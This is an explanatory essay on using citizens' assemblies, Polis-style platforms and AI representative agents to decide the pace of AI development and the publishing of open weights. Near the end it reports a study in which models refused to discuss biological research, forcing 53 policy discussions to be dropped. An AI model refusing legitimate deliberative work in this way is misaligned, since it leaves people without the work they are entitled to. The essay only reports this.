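Governments that want to race to develop AI might expect to dislike an assembly's decision on speed. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Such a government would probably accept an assembly that checks whether others are keeping a promise more readily than one that also decides how fast everyone may develop AI.

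### Other designs for a global assembly

A single worldwide assembly is only one way to involve the public. In 2024, Connected by Data and two partners published a paper with five options, which the group presented in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024).

| Option | How it would work | Possible use in decisions about pace or openness |
|---|---|---|
| Review of summits and scientific reports | Citizens assess what governments and experts have concluded | Judging an existing plan |
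| Global assembly | Members write consensus reports meant to influence policy and public debate | Agreeing on which risks are acceptable |
| Distributed dialogue | Partners hold local discussions within a common framework, and a global report combines the results | Finding out where countries disagree |
| Collective intelligence | Digital platforms collect views from large numbers of people | Getting answers quickly |
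| Commissioning body | Experts pay to have AI questions added to other deliberations, such as a standing climate assembly | Studying a narrow question, such as AI's energy use |

A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly was launched in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, according to *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* by Patel and Wilson (2025), who both help to run the assembly. It started with climate change and planned to turn to AI in early 2026. Patel and Wilson admit that few experiments in citizen deliberation on AI have had a realistic strategy for influencing the people with power. Their own assembly faces this problem too, since none of the three governments they name controls a leading AI lab.

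The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

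This approach could bring more countries into the discussion without waiting for the United States and China to agree. But the supporters listed on the campaign's website are mostly universities and groups that work on public participation or digital rights. They include no frontier AI company or open-source software project, so an assembly on open weights would need to find witnesses from those groups elsewhere.

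### Time, expertise and secret information

AI may change too quickly for an assembly to keep up. National assemblies can take months, and a global one would also have to recruit and translate across many countries. Landemore had doubts about timing in August, a month before her proposal with Tang. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she suggested starting with an online consultation run by AI models, which could produce a draft within months. People would then improve the draft in live online discussions and, if there was time, national assemblies and a final global assembly could amend or replace it.

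*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes dividing the work among parallel juries, each studying a different part of a problem, with panels that can reconvene quickly. This would save time, but if one jury studied only the benefits of open weights and another only the dangers, each might reach a sensible conclusion without anyone comparing the two.

A related objection is that the subject is too technical. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, concedes that AI policy is often complex and changes quickly, but objects that the same small groups currently decide it behind closed doors. Landemore argued in earlier academic work that a diverse group can make better decisions than a smaller group of experts. But Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, cite research indicating that this advantage shrinks as problems become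 larger and more complex, and deciding the pace of frontier AI is a very large problem.

Some of the evidence about dangerous models also has to stay secret. Members don't need the details of a biological weapon to decide how much risk is worth accepting, but they need an honest summary. Specialists from opposing sides could read the secret material and tell members whether they agree with the summary.

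Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, gives the most useful reply to all three objections by distinguishing four tasks. Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to setting values, including how much risk society should bear, and to reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. In an emergency, officials should choose the response, but an assembly can help set the limits on their powers in advance.

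By this division, an assembly could decide how long people should wait for AI's benefits in return for lower risk, but it shouldn't decide whether a particular lab's training run broke the agreement. The assembly would then have a smaller role in Landemore and Tang's plan, because the witness would mostly report what inspectors had found. The assembly could still judge whether the inspectors were independent and whether officials acted on their warnings.

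### Dividing the decision on open weights

The same division can separate the questions about publishing a model's weights that an assembly should answer from those it should leave to specialists.

| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| How much extra risk of severe harm is acceptable in return for more competition, research and privacy? | The assembly |
| If tests are inconclusive, should the developer be allowed to publish? | The assembly |
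| How much does this model help an attacker, compared with what is already available? | Technical evaluators |
| What may officials do in an emergency, and for how long? | The assembly, in advance |
| Should officials use those powers today? | Officials, within the limits |
| Did the developer, evaluators and officials follow the rules? | The assembly, with technical advice |

The question about inconclusive tests is probably the most valuable one to put to an assembly, because MIRI and advocates of a marginal-risk standard disagree about who has the burden of proof in such cases, and evaluators can't settle that by testing.

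Values and technical facts can't be completely separated. An assembly might say that no release should add more than a one in 100,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people. Evaluators can't measure that chance reliably, so they would have to turn the limit into something they can test, such as whether novices using the model get further on a dangerous task than novices using a search engine. An easy test could weaken the standard without anyone announcing a change. The assembly should therefore meet again to question the evaluators about the test before developers start using it.

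Reviewing decisions afterwards is also less useful for open models than for closed ones, because the findings can only affect the next release. An assembly on open weights should therefore spend most of its time on the rules for publishing them.

An assembly couldn't settle openness and pace entirely separately. If the closed labs alone paused for a year, developers of open models might make up their lag of six to twelve months. The labs would then face the competition they had feared, and anyone could get a copy of a model as capable as the labs' best.

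### Authority, framing and elected governments

Even a well-designed assembly would have no legal power over states or companies. In her August essay, Landemore compares the document she hopes for to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite although no court enforces it directly. She suggests that anyone who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. Losing these might worry smaller countries, but is not much of a threat to the United States, whose companies design the most advanced AI chips.

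A company could give an assembly real authority without a treaty. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested replacing OpenAI's appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world, or adding one to the board. But a company that let its assembly slow it down could be the only one to hold back, which is the worst outcome in a stag hunt.

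Whoever runs the assembly could also influence its answer. Landemore would start by having chatbots ask people what they want AI to do for them, if anything, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. These are good open questions, but none is directly about how fast AI should develop or whether companies should publish weights. The companies that own the chatbots would have an interest in how their models summarised the replies.

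Landemore acknowledges some of this, citing an investigation by The Economist that found the values of 25 leading AI models were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She suggests having several models check one another's work, but says a few labs would still control the models. Publishing the replies, with names removed, would let outsiders check the summaries. A consultation on American chatbots would also miss most people in China, whose government is one of the two that matter most in the race.

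Another worry is that assemblies could displace elected governments. Voters can remove a legislator who makes a bad decision about AI, but they have no such power over an assembly's members, who leave once their work is done. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to lasting democratic publics. Safety campaigners and open-source developers will still be around when a legislature debates the assembly's report, and may influence the outcome more than the report does.

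Austin points out that a handful of executives and officials currently make these decisions in private, without political accountability. An assembly that advised a legislature would take no power from voters and might give them some. A global assembly with binding powers would be much harder to justify, since it could stop a country from carrying out a policy its voters had chosen.

### Are there faster ways to ask the public?

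Taiwan has used online tools to consult more people than could fit in a room. In Polis, an open-source program, people write short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups participants who vote alike and shows which statements have support across the groups. It has no reply button, so people can't get drawn into arguments. Taiwan used it in 2015 to discuss Uber. The online discussions led to changes in the law, according to Boston Global Forum's *Audrey Tang calls for AI to be trained in spirit of cooperation* (2026).

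Polis can find unexpected agreement quickly, but it doesn't require participants to study the evidence. If anyone can join, it also over-represents people with strong opinions, as GM Nation did.

In 2024 Taiwan combined online discussion with random selection to tackle fraudulent advertisements that impersonated real people. Tang says the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people who were representative of the population. They met online in groups of about ten, with AI acting only as a facilitator. An idea went forward only if its supporter persuaded the rest of the group. Tang says a Taiwanese AI model then combined the proposals from 44 groups, and that the resulting package won support from several parties in the legislature.

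In a speech in March, Tang (2026) said that 85% of participants endorsed the main package and the rest could live with it. Tang also said that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year, and credited giving people a voice. These figures are impressive if they are right, but they come from someone who helped to convene the assembly, and the new laws and the platforms' response to them may explain most of the fall. Taiwan's legislature could regulate advertising in Taiwan, but it can't set the pace of AI development in California or China.

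AI agents might be faster still. Anthis and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf. Each of 746 participants tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities: joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent to one, and giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves, but they liked the agents better than the single model. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. However, the participants who spoke for themselves were talking to four AI agents, not other people, so the study can't show how the agents compare with a citizens' assembly.

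The researchers also ran nearly 6,000 discussions between agents that represented simulated people. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four other models, while those based on Mistral Large had less. In a real consultation, people who knew how to instruct an agent, or could pay for a better one, might have more than their share of influence.

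Agents might also agree too easily for their discussions to help settle a serious dispute. In an earlier experiment, they wrote policies for governing groups of AI agents, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because they already agreed. The researchers had them divide budgets instead, to force some disagreement. The researchers also had to drop 53 discussions because the models refused to talk about biological research. Such refusals would seriously hamper a debate about open weights.

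Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels have criticised simulations that do replace it, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. An agent can predict what someone would say about publishing a model's weights, but that person hasn't heard the evidence, questioned a witness or agreed to accept the risk.

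Anthis and colleagues suggest using such agents for decisions that depend on information companies and governments can't share. An agent could read a secret safety report and argue about it for the person it represents. But she couldn't read the report herself, so she couldn't know whether the agent had argued well, or whether she would still have agreed with it.
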